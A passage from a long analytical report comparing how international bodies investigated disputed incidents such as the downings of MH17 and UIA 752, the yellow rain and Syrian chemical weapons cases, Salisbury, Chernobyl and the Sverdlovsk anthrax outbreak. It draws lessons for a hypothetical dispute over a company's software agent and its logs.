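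The recorders could not identify the weapon. The BBC's *MH17 report* explained that investigators relied instead on the pattern of damage, explosive residues and fragments shaped like bow ties. The Dutch Safety Board identified the warhead as a 9N314M and calculated that the missile had come from somewhere within an area of 320 square kilometres, but did not say who had fired it.

Russia had an accredited representative in this inquiry and used its right to comment on the draft report. The Dutch Safety Board's *Appendix V Consultation Part A* prints the objections beside the Board's replies. One objection was that the Board had ignored data from Almaz-Antey, the Russian state company that makes the Buk. The Board answered that its work with the company and two Dutch laboratories had identified only one warhead with bow-tie fragments, the 9N314M. According to DW's *Dutch report*, Almaz-Antey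 told journalists on the day of the final report that any Buk must have come from the village of Zaroshenske. The company placed the launch in territory that Ukraine's government controlled.

#### The criminal case

The Joint Investigation Team consisted of police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine. They used intercepted phone calls, phone-mast records, witness accounts, and photographs and videos of a missile launcher on the road. They concluded in 2016 that the launcher had come from Russia and returned there, and in 2018 that it belonged to the Russian army's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

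In July 2015 Malaysia asked the UN Security Council to create an international tribunal, which all states would have had to assist. Eleven of the fifteen members voted in favour and three abstained, but Russia called the proposal premature and vetoed it. The case went to a Dutch court instead.

In November 2022 the Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian separatist in their absence and sentenced them to life imprisonment. It found that the missile was launched from a field near Pervomaiskyi, in separatist-held territory, and rejected Almaz-Antey's alternative launch site. It acquitted a third Russian, Oleg Pulatov, who knew about the missile, for lack of evidence that he had contributed to the launch. The judges accepted that the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but this was still murder under Dutch law.

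Nobody has publicly identified the crew or the person who gave the order to fire. In February 2023 the investigators reported strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had approved the supply of the missile system to the separatists. They did not consider this conclusive evidence, and they suspended the investigation.

#### The cases against Russia as a state

The Netherlands and Australia brought their case to the ICAO Council in 2022. They relied on Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's members adopted the article in 1984 because of Flight 007. The Council voted in the two countries' favour on 12 May 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025). The American Society of International Law (ASIL) dates the formal decision to 30 June.

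On 9 July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the acts of both its soldiers and the separatists, so the judges did not need to decide which of them had launched the missile. They too thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military target. The Kremlin dismissed the judgment.

Russia objects mainly to who investigated. In a statement quoted in Australian Aviation's *Canberra slams Russia's 'deplorable' MH17 appeal*, it complained that one interested party, the Netherlands, had run the inquiries and another, Ukraine, had supplied most of the facts, which it called "adulterated". The complaint about the Netherlands has some force, because the country lost the most people, ran the safety inquiry, led the criminal one, tried the suspects and then sued Russia. But Russia had blocked the tribunal that would have taken the prosecution away from the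 Netherlands. The charge of adulteration is weaker, because Pulatov's lawyers challenged the Ukrainian intercepts in open court and the judges found no sign of manipulation. Two international bodies with few Dutch members have since reached the same conclusion about Russia's responsibility.

Russia withdrew from the ICAO case in 2024, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia appeals UN court ruling over MH17*, but on 18 September 2025 it appealed to the International Court of Justice. AP (2025) reported that Russia was contesting the ICAO Council's jurisdiction, choice of law, findings of fact and procedure. Under the Chicago Convention, the appeal suspends the Council's decision. The case was still open in December 2025, when the lawyer Quazi Omar Foysal, in *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction*, discussed how the Court should approach it. The Court took two years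 to decide the previous appeals from the Council, over the air blockade of Qatar.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752: the state that fired leads the inquiry

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles at a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off from Tehran. All 176 people on board died. Iran blamed a technical fault for three days before admitting that its forces had shot the aircraft down. Because the aircraft had crashed in Iran, Annex 13 put Iran in charge of the investigation.

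Iran kept the recorders for six months. In June it agreed to send them to the French bureau, ending a standoff with Canada, Ukraine and France, according to The National's *Ukraine Airlines black box transcript confirms Iran interfered with downed jet*. Iranian civil aviation and judicial officials travelled with the recorders, according to Ukrinform's *Black boxes from downed UIA plane arrive in France*, and an international team of twenty was to examine them.

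Two Canadian investigators attended the reading of the flight recorders (Transportation Safety Board of Canada, *TSB confirms completion of download and preliminary analysis of recorders*, 2020). Annex 13 did not entitle Canada to attend. Canada had lost dozens of citizens, but it had not registered, operated or built the aircraft, so it had only the limited rights that Annex 13 gives a state whose citizens were killed.

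A month later, Iran published a short summary of the recordings, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB confirms receipt of the flight recorder readout report* (2020) confirmed that the summary matched what the Canadians had learned in France. Canada had broken off diplomatic relations with Iran in 2012 and had little reason to help it, so Canada's confirmation carried more weight than Iran's own assurances would have.

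The recordings showed that the flight had been normal until the first missile exploded, but they contained nothing about the missile unit. They continued for 19 seconds after the explosion and ended before the second missile arrived.

Iran's final report of March 2021 was the main source on why the Ukrainian airliner was shot down. Ukrinform's *Iran releases final report on Ukrainian plane crash* quotes its conclusion that an air defence operator had mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. The report also found that the operator fired without a commander's authorisation. Ukraine called the report a "cynical attempt" to hide the truth, according to Sunrise Radio's *Ukraine rejects report*. Canada's safety board objected that it did not explain the underlying reasons for the mistake, or why Iran had left its airspace open to airliners while its air defences were on alert.

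Two Canadian inquiries then disagreed about intent, and the flight recordings fit both accounts equally well. In May 2021 an Ontario judge ruled on a claim by victims' families and found, on the balance of probabilities, that the attack was deliberate. He heard only the families' side because Iran had not defended the case. A month later, a Canadian government forensic team found no evidence of premeditation and blamed the recklessness and incompetence of Iranian officials.

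### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243: a third state leads

On 25 December 2024, something struck an Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft near Grozny in southern Russia. The pilots flew it across the Caspian Sea, but it crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's first explanation was a bird strike, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025).

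Kazakhstan led the investigation because the aircraft crashed there, although the suspected missile had exploded over Russia. Azerbaijan, Russia and Brazil, where the aircraft was made, sent representatives, and ICAO sent an observer, according to Trend. Brazil's air force investigators read the recorders in Brasília in front of Kazakh, Azerbaijani and Russian specialists.

Kazakhstan published its preliminary report within six weeks. It found that "external objects" had struck the aircraft and that the damage resembled missile damage. Two impacts occurred in quick succession at 05:13 UTC, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025). The report did not name a weapon or an owner.

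Russia eventually gave a partial explanation. On 9 October 2025 Putin told Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, that two Russian air defence missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft. He attributed this to Ukrainian drones in the area and technical faults in the air defence system. He promised compensation and a legal assessment of officials' conduct.

Two months after Putin's statement, Kazakhstan's investigators said in an interim report that "warhead elements" had presumably caused the damage but that they could not establish where the warhead had come from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. Russia had by then conceded more than the inquiry could prove. But Putin did not say who had given the order to fire or why the airport was still open, and his statement is the only evidence outsiders have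 of the technical faults.

Azerbaijan's foreign minister was still asking for the promised compensation and legal assessment in February 2026, according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026). The two governments reached an agreement over the crash in April, The Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan Continues Inquiry into AZAL Aircraft Crash Near Aktau* reported. The Kazakh inquiry was continuing in May. According to Report's *Kazakhstan completes AZAL plane expert reviews, finalizing technical findings*, a Kazakh deputy prime minister has promised that the inquiry's final report will describe step by step when the aircraft was hit and why it crashed. The same official suggested that legal conclusions are a matter for Russian law enforcement.

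### What a recording can settle

Flight recorders are best at establishing the order of events. They showed when the explosion over Ukraine occurred and that the disaster over Tehran did not begin with a fault in the aircraft. They can also rule out a theory, as the heading record did for Flight 007. But they record only what happened on the aircraft that was shot down. Evidence about the people who fired came from Soviet command tapes, intercepted calls, and Iranian and Russian admissions.

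In the clearing case, State B's traffic records resemble the airliner's recorders. The company's log is closer to the Soviet command tapes, because it would show what the agent was told to do and what it did next. This makes the log more valuable, and State A has more reason to withhold it. Even a complete log might not reveal whether an official had asked an employee to write the instruction.

Reading a recording in a third country, with every party in the room, stops the host state from misreporting the contents and gives rivals a reason to vouch for facts that suit neither of them. But it did not make Ukraine accept Iran's explanation of the missile launch, because that explanation was not on the recorders.

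Neither a chain of custody nor a neutral laboratory can protect a recording from tampering before it is handed over. Investigators could at least check the 1983 tapes against foreign copies of the same radio traffic. The company's log would be much harder to verify unless an outsider had held its digital fingerprint since before the dispute, making it a sealed log.

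## Physical samples: investigations of chemical weapons

A leaf or a vial of blood has no foreign copy to check it against, unlike the hidden Soviet tapes. Someone has to vouch for where it came from, and a laboratory has to determine what is in it. In the early 1980s, the United States relied on samples that met neither requirement when it accused the Soviet Union of a serious treaty violation.

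### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, said the United States had physical evidence that Soviet-backed forces were using toxins in Southeast Asia. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance that fell like rain. Two American reports eventually listed about 400 alleged attacks in Laos, Cambodia and Thailand.

The laboratory evidence behind Haig's speech was a single leaf and stem from Cambodia. A Thai officer had given them to an American embassy official, and a University of Minnesota laboratory had reported finding trichothecenes, poisons that moulds produce. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) cites declassified memoranda showing that army intelligence staff thought it "ill-advised" to publish without a second test. State Department officials were more concerned with timing the announcement for maximum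 impact.

In January 1982 a British government scientist put a yellow sample under a microscope and saw pollen. All of the samples, at least 100, turned out to be mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added it to help the poison lodge in people's lungs. Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist, proposed a simpler explanation, that the spots were wild honeybee droppings. In 1984 he and two colleagues in Thailand watched a swarm cover an acre with droppings while flying too high to be seen easily from the ground.

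*The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) describes how the toxin results were also discredited. The Minnesota laboratory had handled large amounts of trichothecenes for years, so traces could have contaminated its tests. A US Army laboratory found no trichothecenes in any of 251 environmental samples, and neither it nor its British counterpart could find them in the sample for which Minnesota had reported the highest level. A 1987 army intelligence report recorded 24 positive results among 146 people who were supposed to be unexposed controls.

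The interviews were also unreliable. Interpreters had chosen only refugees who said they had witnessed attacks. When a new American team began questioning people again in 1983, one man who had earlier claimed to have seen gassings "with his own eyes" said that others had told him about them.

Meselson and Robinson were leading critics of the US accusation, but much of their evidence comes from the US government's own laboratories and telegrams. Bee droppings account for the yellow samples, though this does not prove that nobody ever used a chemical weapon against the Hmong. Some Hmong still reject the explanation, and the US government never withdrew the accusation.

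The UN General Assembly had meanwhile asked for an impartial investigation. The accused governments would not cooperate, so in 1981 the experts, who came from Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Peru, could visit only refugee camps in Thailand, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Poison probe fails*. They returned to the region the next year and also interviewed Afghan refugees in Pakistan. The US State Department telegram *Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1982) reproduces their conclusions. Two Hmong said that yellow powder had harmed their skin two weeks earlier, but doctors diagnosed a fungal infection at least three months old. The experts could not establish whether the samples they received came from places that had been attacked. They called the allegations unproven, but would not rule out "some sort of toxic chemical substance". Their report took two years, and neither side could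 use it to settle the dispute.

### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

UN experts did better in the Iran–Iraq war because Iran, the victim, let them in. Between 1984 and 1988 they repeatedly confirmed the use of chemical weapons against Iranians. In 1987 the General Assembly turned these improvised missions into a permanent arrangement, the Secretary-General's Mechanism.

*Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) describes how the UN Secretary-General investigates alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. Any UN member can request an investigation. The Secretary-General should decide within 24 hours and send a team within 48 hours, using experts and laboratories that governments nominated in advance. Two laboratories analyse the samples, and a third can step in if they disagree. The Security Council has no vote, so none of its permanent members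 can veto an investigation. But the team still needs the host state's consent to enter, and in 2013 it took five months to get a team into Syria.

An accused state can also use the Mechanism to clear itself. Armenia did so in 1992, after Azerbaijan accused it of a chemical attack, and the experts found no evidence of one. Investigators may get access and still reach no conclusion, as happened the same year after Mozambique asked for an investigation.

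### How the OPCW handles a sample

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has enforced the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 and has 193 member states. Its procedure addresses most of the problems in the yellow rain case.

1. Inspectors collect the sample themselves, record where and how, and seal the container so that nobody can open it unnoticed.
2. They divide the sample into eight portions. According to OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, the inspected state keeps one for reference, inspectors use two for tests on the spot, and five remain for laboratories elsewhere.
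3. An OPCW official travels with the sealed sample. On one journey that OPCW (2003) documented, a staff member escorted the container by road from Luxembourg and handed it to the head of the OPCW's own laboratory.
4. That laboratory repacks the real sample with a control, which contains a chemical it has chosen, and a blank, which contains the same background material without the chemical. The outside analysts do not know which is which.
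5. At least two designated laboratories analyse the set independently.

Designated laboratories are national laboratories that have passed the OPCW's tests. They must take a test at least once a year, and their last three results must include at least two A's and nothing below a B (OPCW 2026). The OPCW can suspend a laboratory that fails. It does not reveal which laboratories worked on a case, according to its *Designated Laboratories*.

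Blanks and a second laboratory might have shown that the Minnesota results were unreliable before Haig's speech, but neither would show that someone had planted a chemical at the site before sampling. The reference portion is also limited because it goes to the state that hosts the inspection, which may be the victim rather than the accused.

In wartime, inspectors often cannot reach the site and must rely on samples that others bring them. They start a chain of custody when they receive a sample, question the person who collected it, and compare it with photographs, medical records and other witnesses' accounts. They can also have doctors in a safer country draw survivors' blood while they watch. After a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, inspectors attended autopsies in Turkey. They received soil and other material from rescue workers, and the Syrian government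 supplied samples it had obtained from the town. Both sets contained sarin, a nerve agent. Because two enemies had independently supplied samples containing the same chemical, the match partly made up for the gap in the chain of custody before inspectors received them.

### Four mandates in Syria

Between 2013 and 2018, governments created four inquiries into chemical attacks in Syria's civil war and kept changing the rules on whether investigators could name a culprit.

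| Inquiry | Created by | Could it name a culprit? | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's mission, 2013 | UN Secretary-General | No | None fixed; "clear and convincing evidence" for Ghouta |
| Fact-Finding Mission, from 2014 | OPCW, with Syria's agreement | No | None fixed at first; "reasonable grounds" for Douma |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism, 2015–2017 | UN Security Council, unanimously | Yes | Its own scale of "sufficient", "substantial" and "overwhelming" evidence |
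| Investigation and Identification Team, from 2018 | OPCW members, by majority vote | Yes | Reasonable grounds |

#### Ghouta: sarin without a culprit

The UN team under Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist, was already in Damascus to study earlier incidents when rockets hit the suburb of Ghouta on 21 August 2013. Four days later, Syria agreed to a visit, and the team worked there during brief ceasefires. Two Syrian officials then observed the handling of the samples.

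The team reported in September that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin. The UN had forbidden it to try to determine who fired them, but its report also gave the compass bearings along which two rockets had arrived. Human Rights Watch extended the lines until they crossed at a Syrian military base more than nine kilometres away. Two American weapons analysts then calculated that the rockets could fly only about two kilometres, which ruled out that base but did not clear the government. These outsiders were attempting the attribution with less information than the UN team had.

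Russia accepted that someone had used sarin but blamed the rebels. It still joined the United States in pressing Syria to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrender its stockpile. President Bashar al-Assad's government did both while denying the attack, so the finding had a large practical effect even though Syria admitted nothing.

#### The Fact-Finding Mission

The OPCW set up its Fact-Finding Mission in April 2014 to examine reports of chlorine attacks in Syria. The Syrian government consented, partly because the mission could determine only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. That May, attackers hit the inspectors' convoy with a bomb and gunfire on its way to the rebel-held town of Kafr Zeita, and the mission afterwards relied heavily on interviews outside Syria. It still concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that chlorine had been used in three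 villages. Witnesses had heard helicopters, which only the government flew. Syria rejected the implication that it was responsible, and the mission had no power to investigate further.

#### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia voting in favour, created a joint UN-OPCW body to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The body blamed the Syrian air force for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for two attacks with sulphur mustard. In October 2017 it said it was confident that Syria had released the sarin at Khan Shaykhun.

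The chemical evidence was unusually good because the OPCW had kept samples of a sarin ingredient that Syria surrendered in 2014. Analysts found the same distinctive impurities in that ingredient and in the sarin from the town. Without Syria's samples for comparison, they could have identified the sarin but not its likely maker.

The investigation had real weaknesses that Russia could cite. The investigators never reached Khan Shaykhun, and they took no samples at the airbase from which the aircraft had supposedly flown. They also reported that hospitals had recorded 57 patients as admitted before the attack. They thought this might reflect confused record-keeping or an attempt to stage evidence, but that it did not outweigh the other evidence. Russia, which had already vetoed a tribunal for MH17, vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came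 out and twice more in November, and the mandate expired.

#### The Investigation and Identification Team

In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation take over the job of identifying perpetrators in Syria, over the objections of Russia and Syria. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign responsibility and that the convention gave the OPCW no such power. Supporters replied that a state should not be able to veto an inquiry into its ally, and that the convention allows its members to act against violations.

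The new team began work in June 2019. It investigates incidents in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found that a chemical weapon was used or likely used, and on which the Joint Investigative Mechanism did not reach a final conclusion. OPCW (2023) stresses that the team is not a court and cannot assign individual criminal guilt. Assad's government refused to cooperate with the team.

Its first report, in 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Al-Bab (2020) quotes the report's finding that a Su-22 jet from Shayrat airbase dropped a bomb containing sarin at about six in the morning on 30 March. The team's coordinator said that attacks of this kind would have needed orders from the military's higher command, according to The Times of Israel's *Watchdog*. The team had no written order and inferred this from how the armed forces worked. In 2024 it also blamed the Islamic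 State group for shelling the town of Marea with sulphur mustard, Arab News reported.

Syria and Russia rejected the findings against Assad's forces, but other states relied on them. In April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before.

### Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a besieged suburb of Damascus that rebels were about to surrender. *The OPCW FFM's Report on the April 7th 2018 Douma Chemical Attack* (Bellingcat, 2019) counts at least 34 bodies in videos from one apartment building. A yellow gas cylinder lay over a hole in the building's roof terrace, and another lay on a bed in a house nearby. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites a week later, before any inspector had seen either building.

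The Fact-Finding Mission's inspectors were in Damascus by then, but Syrian and Russian officials, whose forces now controlled Douma, delayed their entry, citing security risks. Gunmen fired on a UN security team that went ahead of them. The inspectors entered on 21 April, two weeks after the deaths. Residents had buried the victims, and the inspectors never got the bodies exhumed, so they had no autopsy results.

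#### What the mission found

The mission reported in March 2019. Laboratories found none of the nerve agent that some parties had alleged, but they did find chlorinated compounds in samples from both buildings. Chlorine gas disperses quickly, and bleach can leave some of the same compounds, so the inspectors also used videos, interviews and calculations by three outside engineering experts. The experts thought a falling cylinder could explain the damage to the roofs. The mission concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that it was probably chlorine, as DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019) reported. The mission did not assign blame. Russia said the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, had staged the attack, according to The National's *Chlorine used in attack on Syria's Douma*.

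#### The internal objections

Two OPCW inspectors disagreed with the report, and leaked documents made their objections public in 2019. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had examined the cylinders in Douma, thought it more likely that both were placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had helped draft an early version, complained that managers had rewritten it to make the evidence look stronger. He pointed out that some of the chlorinated compounds were present at only one or two parts per billion.

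Whelan's draft also recorded that victims in the videos had foam around their mouths and seemed to have collapsed close together, although chlorine usually kills more slowly and people try to escape it. German military toxicologists whom the team consulted in June 2018 doubted that chlorine explained this. The final report left out their opinion. Transcend Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’*, which takes the dissenters' side, says the OPCW has since admitted, in a legal dispute with Whelan, that it concealed the consultation.

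Academic critics found faults that did not depend on the leaks. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW Fact-Finding Mission* objected that the mission had merged all its witnesses' accounts into one without analysing the contradictions, and had not considered any competing explanation. If the inspectors were wrong, three governments had bombed Syria over a staged event, and the only institution able to say so had hidden its doubts.

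#### The OPCW's reply and the 2023 attribution

Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general, said in 2020 that the two men were not whistle-blowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Henderson had worked without access to all of the mission's material. Whelan had never gone to Douma, and he left the organisation in August 2018, before the inspectors did most of their analysis. Arias also said that Henderson's assessment was left out because it pointed towards a culprit, which was outside the mission's mandate. He had it passed to the new attribution team.

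That team spent two years on Douma and drew on 70 samples, 66 witness statements, satellite images and computer models of the gas and the falling cylinders. In January 2023 it found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that chlorine from the first had killed 43 people. It said it had followed up the alternative scenarios Syria and other states proposed, but had found no concrete information to support them.

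The report also offered an answer to the medical puzzle. The first cylinder had ruptured on impact and released its gas very fast, making both the basement and the area near the cylinder lethal. According to UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*, Arias explained that some residents were sheltering in the basement, where the gas collected, while others climbed towards the cylinder because they knew chlorine is heavier than air.

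This account is better supported than the staging theory, whose proponents have never explained how 43 people died or who brought their bodies to the building during a bombardment. But a second team from the same organisation, under the same director-general, was unlikely to reassure anyone who thought the first team had suppressed evidence. The OPCW could have published the toxicologists' doubts in 2019 and explained why it disagreed. Aviation investigators can already do this under Annex 13 by appending the comments they reject to their reports.

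Douma also showed that fact-finding is hard to separate from attribution. Separating them helped get inspectors into Syria and let them identify a chemical without first settling who was to blame. But only the government flew helicopters, so an engineer who decided whether the cylinders had fallen or been placed was close to deciding who was guilty. Arias treated Henderson's answer as attribution and kept it out of a report that relied on other engineers' answers to nearly the same question. Investigators of the clearing failure would soon face the same problem. If they found that the commands came from the company's servers in State A, readers would draw a conclusion about the company even if the mandate excluded attribution.

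### What Syria's new government has shown

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Two months later, the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, received an OPCW delegation in Damascus that included the first member of the attribution team to enter Syria, according to OPCW (2026).

In January 2026, the fifth attribution report, OPCW (2026), blamed the Syrian air force for a chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, in which a helicopter dropped a cylinder that injured 35 named people and affected dozens more. According to Ahram Online's *Assad forces injured 35 in 2016 chlorine attack*, the OPCW said this was the first time Syria had cooperated with such an investigation and praised the "full and unfettered access" it gave.

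Inspectors have also used the new access to correct Assad's account of his arsenal. In May 2026 the OPCW disclosed that it and the Syrian authorities had found a cache of chemical weapons that his government never declared, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that by September the authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, argues that the bomb types and a recovered production chemical link the programme to the attacks on Ghouta and Ltamenah. The OPCW's members restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

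Assad's fall has mainly affected the testimony about Douma. In April 2018, Russia brought Syrian witnesses, including hospital staff, to The Hague to say that there had been no chemical attack. After Assad fell, medics who had treated victims told journalists that his officials had pressured them into giving false accounts.

None of this reverses an earlier attribution, but it is not neutral confirmation either, because Syria's new leaders fought Assad and gain from proof of his crimes, just as he gained from denying them. His government's own papers would be harder to dismiss. Syria has given the OPCW about 100,000 documents on the weapons programme, according to *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program* (Jeles, 2026). If they include orders or flight logs, investigators could finally test their inference that senior commanders approved the attacks. The record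 will probably stay incomplete. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*) that he did not expect a fully accurate declaration, partly because Israeli air strikes had complicated the search.

### Salisbury: should a suspect take part?

A month before Douma, a nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Skripal was a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of agents that Soviet scientists had developed, and accused Russia. Russia denied the accusation and asked for a sample.

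Britain invited the OPCW to check its analysis. Inspectors took their own samples from the site and drew blood from the victims. Designated laboratories then confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The OPCW noted the chemical's high purity but did not say who had made it. At Britain's request, it gave the full report to all its member states, including Russia.

On 4 April 2018, Russia, with support from China and Iran, asked the OPCW's Executive Council to approve a joint Russian-British investigation. Six members voted in favour, fifteen against and seventeen abstained, leaving the proposal far short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

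Russia's case had some merit. The Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to resolve doubts by consulting each other, and allows ten days to answer a formal request for clarification. Britain had given Russia little more than a day to explain itself. Russia also could not test the British evidence without a sample. Seventeen states abstained in the vote, which suggests that many governments did not want to endorse either side. A suspect that has examined the evidence also has a harder time calling it fabricated later, as Russia's part in reading the Flight 007 recorders had shown.

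When Russia proposed a joint investigation of the Skripal poisoning, Britain answered that nothing in the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges a victim to investigate jointly with the likely perpetrator, and called the idea perverse. A Russian team could have learned how British laboratories detect nerve agents, what the police knew and where the Skripals were. It could also have stalled the inquiry by withholding its agreement.

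Russia's later conduct strengthened the British argument. Ten days after the vote, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov quoted what he said were a Swiss laboratory's confidential results, showing traces of BZ, an incapacitating drug that NATO countries had once possessed. The OPCW replied that the substance was a precursor of BZ, and that its own laboratory had put it in the control sample to test the analysts. Lavrov's false story was thus based on a safeguard against error. The Netherlands later revealed that, in the same week, it had caught four Russian military intelligence officers preparing to hack into the OPCW's network from a car park next door.

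Britain later charged three Russian military intelligence officers, and a British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia still denies any part in it.

A suspected state can take part in an investigation without sharing control of it. Syrian officials watched the handling of the Ghouta samples, and Russia's experts sent objections to the Dutch investigators of MH17, but neither government could stop the investigation. In the clearing case, State B could reasonably let A's experts examine a copy of its traffic records and publish their objections, but not let them veto the findings. B would be asking A for similar access to the company's log.

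## Records and sites controlled by the suspected state

If State B asked for the company's log, State A might instead offer a summary, or an engineer to explain the log's contents. Investigators would then have to judge State A by its own account of the evidence. Nuclear experts faced the same problem after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, as did the scientists who went to Wuhan in 2021 to look for the origin of COVID-19.

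### Chernobyl: how the blame moved

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during an electrical test, and winds carried the fallout across Europe. That August, Soviet scientists explained the accident to more than 500 experts from 62 countries at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The agency's safety advisory group, INSAG, then wrote its report in a week.

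The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), usually called INSAG-1, drew on Soviet documents and conversations with the Soviet experts. It praised their "frank and open presentation" and blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", combined with features of the reactor. It also warned that some details would probably turn out to be wrong. Everyone at the Vienna meeting depended on the same source, so the size of the audience did little to protect against error.

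Two Soviet committees later re-examined the accident, and INSAG used their work to revise its own account. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, withdrew or changed several of the criticisms of the operators.

| What happened | INSAG-1, 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor ran below 700 megawatts | Against the rules | No rule forbade it, though one should have; Soviet experts had said otherwise |
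| Power fell almost to nothing before the test | Operator error | Newer reports suggested no operator error |
| Operators switched off the emergency cooling | Against the rules | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval; did not affect the accident |
| Operators blocked the shutdown linked to the turbines | Against the rules; this shutdown would have saved the reactor | Allowed; this shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
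| Operators withdrew too many control rods | Against the rules | Against the rules, but they did not know how dangerous it was and probably could not see the figure |

INSAG-7 also described a flaw in the control rods that the Soviet delegation had not mentioned in Vienna. Control rods absorb neutrons and so slow the nuclear reaction. Each of these rods had a length of graphite beneath it, and when the rod was fully withdrawn, 1.25 metres of water lay below the graphite. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite. When the operators pressed the emergency button, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing part of the rod arrived, and the reaction there sped up. INSAG thought this was probably a decisive factor in the explosion.

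Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had discovered the flaw in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and promised changes but made none. The Soviet Union had started up fourteen other reactors of this type, so it had a reason to prefer an explanation that blamed the night shift. A company whose agent maintains software at hundreds of banks would have a similar reason to blame the employee who wrote the instruction.

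INSAG still faulted the operators, above all for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that INSAG-7 was wrong too. He said he had pointed out one of its errors to the IAEA in 1987. Dyatlov was defending himself, and the Soviet delegation in 1986 also had interests to protect.

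Outsiders seem to have identified the rod flaw before the Soviet Union admitted it. After the Vienna meeting, some analysts could not reproduce the power surge from the figures Soviet scientists had published, so they looked for a missing mechanism. Western studies were apparently the first to propose the rods, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in 1987. Although the Soviet account had misled INSAG, outsiders could test it against the published figures.

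### Sverdlovsk: addresses, graves and the wind

In April and May 1979, an anthrax epidemic killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies said spores had escaped from a military laboratory, which raised the question of whether the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who helped discredit the yellow rain accusation, spent years asking to visit Sverdlovsk. In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States instead and described 96 cases of anthrax, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. Sixty-four of the intestinal patients had died. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that the members of their group who heard the doctors found the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

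They finally reached the city in June 1992, six months after the Soviet Union collapsed, and returned in August 1993. Local officials told them that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team rebuilt the list of victims from other sources. They compared the Russian government's list of 68 dead, made to compensate the families, with gravestones and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. From these sources they compiled a table of 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived.

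The researchers knew where 66 of these patients lived and worked. They mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April, and 57 of these locations were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long. The strip ran from the military laboratory, known as Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Three more patients lived inside the strip but worked elsewhere.

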